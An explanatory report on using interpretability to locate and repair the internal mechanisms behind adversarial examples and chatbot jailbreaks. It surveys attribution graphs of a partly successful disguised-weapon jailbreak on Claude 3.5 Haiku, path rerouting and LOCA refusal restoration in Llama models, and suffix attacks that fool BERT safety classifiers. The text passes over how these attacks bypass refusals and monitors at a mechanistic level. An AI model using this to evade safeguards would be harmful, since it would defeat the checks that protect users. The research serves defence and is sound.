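# Using interpretability to guide defences against adversarial attacks

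## Adversarial vulnerability, interpretability and the proposal to join them

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. Its developers choose the arithmetic and the training procedure, and training then sets millions or billions of numbers called parameters. Nobody writes down the rule the network ends up following. Neural networks sort images, filter spam and run chatbots, often very accurately, but an attacker can usually build an input that makes one fail. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and defences against them.

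Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that studies what the parts of trained networks compute. Several researchers have suggested that it could help with defence. Attackers can find working attacks on chatbots by trial and error, while defenders mostly do not know why those attacks work. This imbalance motivated the research in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026). If part of a network lets an attack through, a defender who found and understood that part might know what to change.

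### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. In the usual illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added an imperceptible pattern to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, changed its answer. The new answer was "gibbon", according to the caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that reprints the picture. The pattern changed each colour value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

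Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the formal version. Let $x$ be the original input, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the model and $\mathcal{D}$ a measure of distance. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$\mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne y .$$

For images, researchers often take $\mathcal{D}$ to be the largest change to any single colour value, written $\ell_\infty$. A limit of $\epsilon = 8/255$ lets the attacker move each value by at most eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. A change this small should not alter what the image shows, so any change in the model's answer counts as an error.

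Goodfellow and colleagues made their example with one calculation. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is, and its gradient shows, for every pixel, which direction of change makes the loss grow. The attacker moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The steps are tiny, but they all push the same way. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. Take 150,000 colour values, an average weight of 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, and the shift comes to 10.5. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out, which is why researchers speak of a worst-case change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness, though other explanations compete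 with theirs.

Ordinary testing can miss such failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A test with a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that cause one.

### Jailbreaks

The counterpart in language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker might present the request as part of a role-play, spread it over a long conversation, or append a string of gibberish found by a search algorithm.

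Someone attacking a chatbot is not limited to small changes to the input, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Position*. In image classification, the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack, because the correct label changes too, so it makes sense to allow only changes that leave the picture looking the same. A chatbot's developers want it to give no harmful answer to any prompt, so the attacker may write anything.

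Success is also harder to recognise. A wrong label is easy to identify, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers commonly ask a second language model to judge the replies. Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any reply except a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. An attacker can also satisfy a loose definition without learning anything new, by asking a model to repeat harmful text already in the prompt. In the same paper, Rando and colleagues describe robustness to small changes in images as still largely unsolved after a decade of work, even though that problem is more clearly defined.

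### Threat models and measures of robustness

Any claim that a defence works needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and what counts as success. For example, a complete threat model could specify that the attacker has the model's parameters, may change each colour value by at most 8/255, and succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge and may only be able to send queries. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker also knows the defence, as cryptographers do with their own algorithms. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

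Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when each is attacked within the stated limits, and clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack. For jailbreaks, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the failure the attacker wants. Robust accuracy and attack success rate mean little without their threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across different threat models. When measuring robust accuracy, testers usually can't compute the worst possible change exactly, so they rely on the strongest attack they have. If that attack is weak, the model looks more robust than it is.

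### Adversarial training

The most studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs, or on attacked internal states, so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

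Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding parameters that keep even that loss low. In practice, the training program approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient step above in smaller moves and brings the input back inside the allowed set after each move. The program then updates the parameters on the attacked inputs and starts again.

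Adversarial training makes classifiers more robust to attack but less accurate on ordinary inputs. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early version, the error rate on attacked images of handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, robust models under the 8/255 limit were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The most robust of them correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images.

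The computation required is also large. A strong test needs dozens of passes through the network to make a single adversarial example, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Training has to run a similar search repeatedly, though usually a shorter one. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images with the methods of the time would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

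### Tools for looking inside a network

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, since single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. One direction that is important for jailbreaks is the refusal direction, which is a chatbot's average activations on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. An experimenter can switch refusal on and off by changing the activations along this direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, cites the discovery of the refusal direction as a finding that both attackers and defenders can use.

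A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a particular task. Much of the work on circuits uses GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a task called indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Tom came in, and Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) treats the model as a graph of 156 components joined by 32,491 connections. The components are 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 blocks that process each word separately. Finding the circuit means finding a small set of these connections that is enough to pick the right name.

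Activation patching tests whether a component matters by running the model on two prompts and copying the component's activation from one run into the other. In Sharkey and colleagues' example, the prompts are "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If copying the activation from the Italy run into the France run changes the answer from Paris to Rome, the component carries information that distinguishes the prompts. Patching doesn't test for information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

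Elimadi uses patching to score a whole circuit. Let $Y$ be the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured in logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next word. A corrupted prompt has the two names swapped. The circuit keeps its activations from the clean prompt and everything else gets activations from the corrupted one. Its faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{Y_{\text{circuit}} - Y_{\text{corrupt}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupt}}} .$$

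If the full model scores 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, a circuit that scores 2 has a faithfulness of 0.75.

Logit attribution takes less compute because it needs no second run. The experimenter takes one component's output and applies the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for words. An attention head might add 2 to the score of "Anna" and subtract 1 from that of "Tom", contributing 3 to the gap between them. The method measures only this direct contribution, so a head that acts through a later component can appear to do nothing.

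Ablation removes a component or direction by setting it to zero or to a typical value, so that the experimenter can see how the model's behaviour changes. Elimadi zeroes features one at a time on the name prompts and measures how far the model's predictions shift across its whole vocabulary. Removing a feature that only helps to choose between names should have little effect on the rest of the vocabulary, while removing one with other functions will have more. A defender would want to know about these wider effects before deleting a feature.

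Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. They use SAEs because networks seem to represent more features than a layer has dimensions. This is called superposition, and some researchers suspect it causes adversarial vulnerability. Elimadi's SAEs rewrite 768 numbers using a dictionary of 12,288 features, of which about 32 are active on each word. The rewriting loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on the output of an SAE with 16 million features, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

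### The proposal

Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher and one of the 29 contributors to that review, had earlier called the study of interpretability and adversarial attacks inseparable. He based this partly on the observation that methods that make a network easier to interpret tend to make it more robust, and the reverse. Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed in 2014 that adversarial training left their network with more localised and interpretable weights. This pattern does not show that either property causes the other, since both might come from regularisation, which discourages a network from learning needlessly complicated solutions.

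Casper's other arguments are more practical. An interpretability tool that lets its user design a working attack has passed a real test, because the user has understood the network well enough to exploit it. People can also learn about a network from attacks, particularly when they can describe in words the feature that fools it. Both fields offer a way to look for failures that have a specific mechanism inside the network but that ordinary testing would never trigger, because the inputs that cause them are hard to find. Casper also wanted interpretability tools to be tested like any other engineering method, however interesting they were.

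In August 2024, Leonard Bereska's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* turned the idea into a research programme. Bereska (2024) notes that there were at least five explanations of adversarial examples and no account that united them. One explanation is that superposition causes them. Another is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot perceive. Bereska wanted researchers to put understanding the mechanisms ahead of improving benchmark scores.

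The proposal has four objectives: investigate how superposition affects interpretability and robustness, reverse-engineer robust models, use interpretability to find and mitigate vulnerabilities, and design training methods that use robustness to make networks more interpretable. It then describes four experiments.

1. Build a measure of superposition, check whether it tracks robustness across different architectures, and try training penalties that pull overlapping features apart.
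2. Train a standard and a robust model on the same task, extract the circuits of both, and compare them.
3. Identify the brittle features or circuits that let attacks through, change the training or the architecture to suit, and measure whether robustness improves.
4. Design attacks on particular circuits or features, and use them to confirm or refute hypotheses about what those parts do.

Only the third experiment would produce a defence. This report calls such a defence an interpretability-guided repair, meaning a change to a model or its activations whose place or form someone chose using an account of the model's internal workings. As Bereska describes it, the experiment measures whether robustness improves but lacks a comparison with a repair chosen without looking inside the model. Bereska does list several dangers, including that the same knowledge would help attackers and that a convincing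 but false interpretation could create a false sense of security.

Sharkey and colleagues reach similar ideas through interpretability. They hold that a good explanation of a network should predict where it fails, so building an adversarial example by hand is a fair test of the explanation. They expect that understanding how jailbreaks work will help developers anticipate new ones, since developers can inspect a model's internals and most users cannot. They acknowledge that interpretability research has so far produced few tools that anyone uses to make leading AI systems safer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, still lists tracing an attack's effects from internal states to outputs as future work.

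### Four claims that have to hold

The agenda depends on a chain of claims, and it can break at any of them.

1. The weakness has a location, meaning a limited set of features or components through which the attack works.
2. People can understand what that location computes.
3. This understanding picks out a better repair than they would have chosen without it.
4. The repair holds for new attacks, which its designers did not have when they built it.

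There is some reason to expect adversarial vulnerability to be concentrated in particular parts of a network. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found that many behaviours of language models run through small parts of the network. But those are mostly things that the network learned to do. An attack on an image can spread its effect over every pixel, and the damage might spread just as thinly inside the network, leaving a defender no particular part to fix.

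People may fail to understand a network even after a successful search. Casper warned that if networks rely on predictive patterns that people cannot perceive, a person may never form an intuitive picture of what a vulnerable network is doing. People can also be confident in a wrong interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues recount a study of BERT, an older language model, in which annotators gave the same direction in its activations dramatically different meanings depending on which texts the examples came from.

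Testing whether understanding leads to a better repair requires comparing that repair with alternatives. Suppose a defender switches off a component identified by circuit analysis, and the attack success rate falls. Switching off another component of the same size might have lowered it as much, and so might ordinary adversarial training with the same amount of compute. Critics whom Sharkey and colleagues cite complain that interpretability research has tended to omit such baselines.

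The hardest requirement to meet is that a repair hold for new attacks. Carlini and colleagues are right that robustness is a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no allowed attack succeeds. Bereska also mentions the "hydra effect", in which a network keeps a capability after someone removes the circuit that carried it, because other parts take over. A vulnerability might survive a repair in the same way.

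A defence can work even if the explanation behind it is false, but its success would then be poor evidence that interpretability had helped.

### The case for training without understanding

Adversarial training does not rely on the first two claims. The developer specifies the allowed changes, and the optimisation finds whatever weakness there is and adjusts every parameter that affects it. Mądry and colleagues stress that if the loss stays low for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, then by definition no allowed attack fools the network on those inputs. An account of the network's features would not strengthen that guarantee.

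The guarantee covers only the perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$, and it holds only if the search finds the worst case among them. Mądry and colleagues support this assumption by restarting the search from up to 100,000 random points around an image, which kept leading to nearly the same loss. They conjecture that no gradient-based attack will do much better, but they do not rule out rare, isolated points with much higher loss.

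A developer can write down $\mathcal{S}$ for small changes to images, but nobody has managed to do so for prompts. Developers of language models instead train against attacks that have already succeeded, or perturb the model's internal activations rather than its text. Rando and colleagues object that neither approach provides security that anyone can quantify. Interpretability is most promising here, because a defender who cannot list the possible attacks might still find a mechanism in the model that many of them use. But an attacker can still try any prompt against a repair to that mechanism, and testing the repair on every prompt is as impossible as training on every prompt.

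## Finding the components that an attack acts on

To repair a network using interpretability, the defender first has to work out which of its parts turn an attacked input into a wrong answer. There are many candidates. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and researchers studying a commercial chatbot may have to sort through millions of features.

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) describes a five-step procedure for narrowing the search for the components that an attack acts on.

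1. Choose a task, collect prompts that call for it, and pick a number that measures how well the model performs it.
2. Patch the model's components one at a time. The components whose replacement lowers that number most make up the circuit.
3. Search for inputs on which the model fails.
4. Use attribution on the failing inputs to see which parts of the circuit push towards the wrong answer.
5. Work out what the guilty component computes.

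The patching uses inputs the model handles correctly, so the procedure works only if the components that perform a task are also the ones that go wrong. That is plausible for a spelling mistake, but a jailbreak might work through components that play no part in ordinary refusals, and a search confined to the refusal circuit would miss them.

### A worked example: GPT-2 and acronyms

García-Carrasco and colleagues tried the procedure on a simple task in which GPT-2 Small should continue "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" with "O". Language models split text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and the researchers built their prompts only from random nouns that are a single token each.

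They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the score of the correct letter minus the score of its closest rival:

$$\text{logit diff} = \text{logit}(a) - \max_{b \in \mathcal{L},\; b \ne a} \text{logit}(b).$$

Here $a$ is the correct letter and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of capital letters. If "O" scores 14 and the next best letter scores 11, the difference is 3. A negative value means a wrong letter scores higher than the correct one.

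To find the circuit, they replaced each head's activation in turn with its activation on a prompt with a different third word. Setting the activation to zero would have been simpler, but it can put a network into a state that it never reaches in normal use. Heads 10.10, 9.9 and 8.11 mattered most (the first number is the layer and the second is the head within it). Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its capital letter.

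A search program then replaced the third word of each prompt with other nouns from the dataset until it had found 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 got the letter wrong. Words beginning with A were about six times more likely to appear among these failures than in the original data, and words beginning with S were about three times more likely.

The next step was attribution. Let $h_c$ be the output of component $c$, and let $W_U[k]$ be the column for token $k$ in the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores. The component's direct contribution to the score of token $k$ is

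$$\text{attr}_k(h_c) = W_U[k] \cdot h_c ,$$

and its contribution to the gap between the correct letter $a$ and a wrong letter $b$ is

$$(W_U[a] - W_U[b]) \cdot h_c .$$

The contributions of everything that feeds the final step add up to the whole gap if we treat the model's last normalisation step as linear. A component with a large negative contribution pushes the model towards the mistake.

All three heads had negative contributions on the failing A prompts, and head 10.10's was considerably larger than the other two. García-Carrasco and colleagues then computed what head 10.10 added to the score of every capital letter and found that it consistently favoured Q. They found the same on the S prompts.

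Four short experiments narrowed the search from 144 heads to one, whose error can be described in a sentence. But the failing inputs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they are ordinary nouns and swapping the third word also changes the right answer. A developer could have found the trouble with A and S without any attack by running GPT-2 on a long list of acronyms and sorting the mistakes by letter. The study is therefore close to ordinary error analysis, though it also usefully locates the error inside the model.

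The experiment also did not test a repair, which García-Carrasco and colleagues left for future work. It therefore doesn't show whether changing head 10.10 would correct the A and S prompts, or how much the change would disrupt the letters that the head copies correctly. García-Carrasco and colleagues believed they were the first to look for vulnerabilities in this way, though *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) credits earlier research on the indirect object task with using a circuit to identify adversarial examples.

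### Attribution graphs of jailbreaks

Refusing a harmful request is harder to describe than copying a letter, and the models that do it are much larger. For these models, researchers often work with features, and arrange the ones that are active on a particular prompt in an attribution graph. Each node is a feature, and each connection estimates how much one feature contributes to another. A researcher can start from a word in the model's reply and follow the connections back towards the prompt.

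Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model. They first trained a replacement, with 30 million features, for the blocks that process each word separately. Error nodes, which nobody can interpret, hold whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. They kept the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original model, so the graphs can't explain why an attention head attended to one word and ignored another. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

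One of their cases is a jailbreak that partly worked. When a user asks Haiku directly how to make a certain weapon, features for the weapon and the idea of making something together activate features for making that weapon. These activate features for harmful requests, and Haiku refuses. The jailbreak disguised the weapon's name, and Haiku put the name back together in its reply before giving some information about the weapon. Someone who saw only the reply would assume that Haiku had recognised the word and answered anyway.

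The graph suggests instead that separate features each promoted one piece of the word, and that the pieces came together only in the output. Before that, the model had no internal representation of the weapon that could have triggered a refusal. Even after the word appeared in the reply, the features for harmful requests stayed weak, with the strongest at about 30% of its level on the direct request. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the attention heads had failed to connect the weapon with the request for instructions.

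They tested this by intervening in Haiku. When they activated a feature for making the weapon at the point where its name appeared, the features for harmful requests became active and Haiku could refuse immediately. When they instead activated features that respond to the same word in more general contexts, the probability of refusal never exceeded 6% at any strength they tried. This strengthens the explanation because it rules out the possibility that any reminder of the weapon would have been enough. However, the intervention that worked was very strong, at ten times the feature's activation later in the same reply.

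Haiku eventually refused, at the start of a new sentence. Features that mark the start of a sentence seemed to matter, so Lindsey and colleagues set them to zero. With the attention patterns frozen, Haiku still refused, but in different words. When they let the attention patterns respond to the change, Haiku kept complying. The most important step in the refusal evidently depended on attention, which the graph leaves out.

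A single case can't establish what jailbreaks have in common. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, looked for a pattern across 30 pairs of prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat, an older open model. Each pair consisted of a harmless prompt and a jailbreak. Wagle and colleagues built a graph for both and measured how much the jailbreak changed the paths through the network. The weight $A$ of a path is the product of the weights of its connections, and the change in path $p$ is

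$$R(p) = \frac{|A(p;\tilde{x}) - A(p;x)|}{A(p;x) + 10^{-10}},$$

where $x$ is the harmless prompt and $\tilde{x}$ the jailbreak. A path whose weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2 scores 0.6. They averaged this score over the heaviest 20 paths in the harmless prompt's graph and called the result path rerouting.

Jailbreaks with more rerouting succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.461 ($p = 0.010$). Three other measures, including the number of suppressed features, showed no significant relationship with success. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route computation around the model's safety mechanisms rather than switching them off. Only four of the 30 jailbreaks succeeded, so a different outcome on one or two prompts could change the correlation considerably.

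Wagle and colleagues tested cause and effect by ablating, for each successful jailbreak, the three features that had newly become most active. None of the four ablations restored refusal. They write in their abstract that targeted interventions improve robustness, but the experiment they report does not support this. The ablations may have failed partly because of the choice of features. The three features accounted for only about 15% of the new activation, and Wagle and colleagues acknowledge that a highly active feature may have little effect on the output.

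### Restoring a refusal with a few changes

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) chose features by their estimated effect and had far better results. Its method, LOCA, compares a harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbroken version that it answers. It then looks for the smallest set of changes to the run on the jailbroken version that makes the model refuse.

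Each change moves the activation at one token along one SAE feature, towards its value in the refused run. Trying every combination of token and feature would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each change:

$$d(i,v) = \big[\nabla_{h_i} \mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j) \cdot v\big]\;\big[(h'_i - h_i) \cdot v\big].$$

The KL divergence measures how much the model's prediction for the first token of its reply to the jailbreak, $p_j$, differs from its prediction for the refused request, $p_o$. The first factor estimates how quickly this divergence changes as the activation $h_i$ moves along the feature direction $v$. The second gives the distance to the matching activation $h'_i$ in the refused run. The change with the most negative product should reduce the divergence most. LOCA makes that change, recalculates all the estimates, and repeats.

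On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA needed an average of six to eight changes in the early layers to bring the refusal back. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. They average their estimates over all the tokens and choose all their features at once, so they miss effects that depend on a particular word or on changes already made. On the larger Gemma-3-27B, LOCA did well only from the middle layers onwards, where it needed about nine changes.

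In Llama's early layers, most of the places that LOCA selected were in the user's request. By the middle layers, they had shifted towards punctuation and the chat-template tokens, which are fixed markers that software adds after the user's message. A claim that a jailbreak acts on certain tokens is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

The selected features are not always easy to understand, even when changing them works. For one jailbreak, Kumar and Ahuja could restore refusal at layer 11 with two changes that make sense, strengthening a feature for harmful requests and weakening one for harmless questions about code. At layer 3, they needed five changes, and the last one strengthened a feature that mostly responds to harmless questions. They think they probably misread that feature.

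LOCA also counts a refusal as restored when the reply starts with the same token as the original refusal. Kumar and Ahuja found cases where this test was wrong, but they consider it a useful substitute for generating the whole reply.

### Patterns across jailbreaks and models

He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference in 2026, covered more ground with a simpler method. They applied logit attribution to five language models under seven types of jailbreak. For each component $c$, they computed a refusal score, its contribution to a token typical of refusals, $w_-$, minus its contribution to one typical of compliant replies, $w_+$:

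$$rs_c = W_U[w_-] \cdot h_c - W_U[w_+] \cdot h_c .$$

This calculation has the same form as the one in the acronym study, with two kinds of reply instead of two letters. To find the components that support refusal, He and colleagues took those with the highest scores on harmful prompts. They used harmless prompts to find the components that support compliance. Jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal components and strengthened the compliance components across all the models and types of attack they tested.

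This breadth makes the pattern less likely to be a peculiarity of one model. It is still only a correlation, because a component's activation could change when the model is about to comply but have little influence on whether it does. The result also seems to conflict with Wagle and colleagues' finding that suppression did not predict success. However, the two groups measured suppression differently, and four successful jailbreaks are too few to resolve the question.

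Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, in *Circuit Discovery Helps To Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, mapped the connections behind compliant replies to jailbreaks in Llama-2-7B-chat. They used edge attribution patching, which estimates from gradients the effect of patching each connection separately. This makes it practical to search a large model for a circuit, though the estimates are less accurate than patching each connection.

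### Early neurons in safety classifiers

Some of the most specific evidence for a shared location comes from safety classifiers, smaller models that screen prompts for harmful content. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (ICML 2026) examines four BERT-family classifiers under suffix attacks, which append text to the prompt.

Patching showed that in all four classifiers, the misleading signal first forms in the early-layer neurons that process the added text, and attention then carries it to the rest of the prompt. Independently developed attacks acted on the same small set of these early neurons, and the researchers could interpret what the neurons responded to.

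Convergence matters to a defender because if every attack exploited different neurons, there would be no stable weakness to repair. The researchers also used their interpretation to find readable inputs that fooled safety monitors about ten times larger, which is good evidence that they had understood something the models share. However, the attacks behind the convergence finding all came from one search method, so people who write their own attacks might exploit other neurons.

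Earlier studies of suffix attacks focused on attention. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) locates chatbots' vulnerability in the flow of information from the suffix to the chat-template tokens just before the reply. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* links the success of suffixes to attention sinks (tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention) and traces their effect to the refusal direction. Reducing the sinks' influence lowered attack success by up to 84%.

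These locations don't necessarily conflict. A chatbot and a classifier may fail in different ways, and within one model a signal can form in early neurons and then travel through attention heads. A study that examined only the attention heads would miss the neurons where the signal formed.

### Where image models change

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of an image model change when training makes it more robust. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Gao and colleagues trained copies of one such model, ViT-B/16, on 10,000 blurred or noisy photographs.

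The paper calls this adversarial training, although blur and random noise are natural kinds of damage, not optimised to fool the model. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. Training on either kind of damage hardly helped with the other.

To see where the improvement arose, Gao and colleagues applied the model's final classification step to its activations at every layer. In the early layers, the trained and untrained models were about equally likely to favour the correct class. In the middle-to-late layers, the models trained on the strongest damage became more likely to favour it than the untrained models. The researchers also trained SAEs near the end of the network, but the features of a clean image and its blurred copy were about as similar in the trained models as in the untrained ones.

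A defender who looked only at the SAE features would have concluded that little had changed in the model, even though its accuracy had risen by ten percentage points. The improvement becomes visible in the middle-to-late layers but may originate elsewhere, since Gao and colleagues did not patch any activations.

### Sources and carriers

The same uncertainty affects head 10.10 in GPT-2, which normally copies the first letter of the third word but writes Q on the failing prompts. The head might attend to the wrong place, or it might attend to the right word and convert it into the wrong letter. Or an earlier component might have already represented the word as one that begins with Q, and the head copies that error. Logit attribution gives the head the same negative score in all three cases because it measures only direct contributions.

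Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by applying patching to the failing prompts. If replacing an early neuron's activation with one from a successful run makes head 10.10 write the correct letter, the error must have arisen before the head. If no earlier replacement helps but changing the head itself does, the head is the more likely source. The two-stage account of the safety classifiers depends on this distinction because both the early neurons and the attention heads take part in the failure.

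Restoring the right behaviour does not identify the source of the error. When Kumar and Ahuja bring back a refusal with six changes, they show that those changes are sufficient in that run. The jailbreak may have acted elsewhere, and the six changes may override its effect later in the computation. This matters less to a defender who only wants a way to stop the jailbreak. Separate experiments are needed to test whether the source of an error is also the best place to edit.

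Ablation can make an important component look irrelevant because of the hydra effect, in which other components compensate for the one removed. Wagle and colleagues suspect that this is why their ablations failed. They mention preliminary signs of it but don't present the data, so a poor choice of features could also explain their result.

### The choice of comparison

Because patching misses whatever the two prompts share, its results depend on which prompts are compared. García-Carrasco and colleagues changed only the third word, so their experiment could not detect components that handle the first two words or recognise that the prompt contains an acronym, which was an advantage for their purpose.

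A suitable comparison is harder to find for jailbreaks. Adding any text to a request changes the model's activations, even if the text has no adversarial effect. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) therefore compares an adversarial suffix with random suffixes of the same length. A jailbreak can also be many times longer than the plain request, so most of its tokens have no obvious counterpart. Kumar and Ahuja repeat or skip tokens of the plain request until the lengths match. They admit that this is arbitrary, but other ways of matching gave similar results.

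A more serious problem is that Wagle and colleagues' measure of path rerouting fails when the harmless prompt and the jailbreak are on unrelated topics. Their main experiment used pairs on similar topics. When they tried 500 further pairs on unrelated topics, path rerouting was exactly zero every time, although 42 of the jailbreaks succeeded. The two graphs in each pair had almost no nodes in common, so there were no shared paths to compare. Wagle and colleagues recognise that these zeros result from how they defined the measure and carry no information about the attacks. Even in the main experiment, the harmless prompts and jailbreaks differed in what they asked for as well as how they asked it, so some of the rerouting may reflect the change of subject.

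Even a carefully chosen comparison can mislead. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, return to the Haiku jailbreak and compare it with a similar prompt that had failed. They had expected the failed prompt to fall between the direct request and the successful jailbreak, which would have made it a good baseline, and Haiku's replies seemed to fit that expectation.

The attribution graph showed that the refusal of the failed jailbreak hardly depended on the features for making the weapon, which had been central to the refusal of the direct request. Chen and Lindsey therefore replaced the harmful verb in the prompt with a harmless one, and Haiku still refused. The disguise, which they had expected to weaken the refusal, had made Haiku more likely to refuse. If they had used this prompt as a baseline without examining its graph, they would have treated two different mechanisms as one.

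The graph was useful because it suggested an experiment that Chen and Lindsey could check without relying on the graph, but it did not explain the refusal. When they traced the features for harmful requests back towards the prompt, they mostly reached error nodes. Some features that appeared to represent making the weapon responded just as strongly to usernames and computer code containing the weapon's name. The public collection of example texts had been too narrow to reveal this.

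## Overlapping features as a cause of vulnerability

Head 10.10 is a fault in GPT-2 Small, so a defender who repaired it would have to start again with the next model. Finding a cause that many networks share would be more useful, because defenders would then know what to look for in a new model. Some interpretability researchers have proposed superposition as such a cause. They argue that when features overlap, an attacker can change one feature by making small changes to many others.

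### How small overlaps add up

A layer with 20 dimensions can hold only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents 100 features in that layer, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap causes little confusion as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. For example, a photograph rarely shows a dog's snout, a steering wheel and a page of sheet music together, so the features for these objects are rarely active at the same time.

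Let feature $i$ have a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and a strength $a_i$, so that the layer's activation is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. A later layer reads a target feature $t$ by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction:

$$v_t \cdot h = a_t + \sum_{i \ne t} a_i\,(v_t \cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's true strength and the sum is interference. On an ordinary input most of the strengths are zero, so the interference is small. The network can also learn a threshold that discards weak readings.

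An attacker can overcome both protections by adding a small nudge $\delta_i$ to many features at once. Let $o_i = v_t \cdot v_i$ be the overlap between feature $i$ and the target. The nudges change the target's reading by $\sum_i \delta_i o_i$. Suppose the attacker has a Euclidean budget of $\epsilon$, meaning that $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ may not exceed $\epsilon$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

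$$\sum_i \delta_i o_i \le \epsilon\,\lVert o \rVert ,$$

where $\lVert o \rVert$ is the length of the vector of overlaps. The two sides are equal when the nudges are proportional to the overlaps, so the best attack pushes hardest on the features that overlap most with the target.

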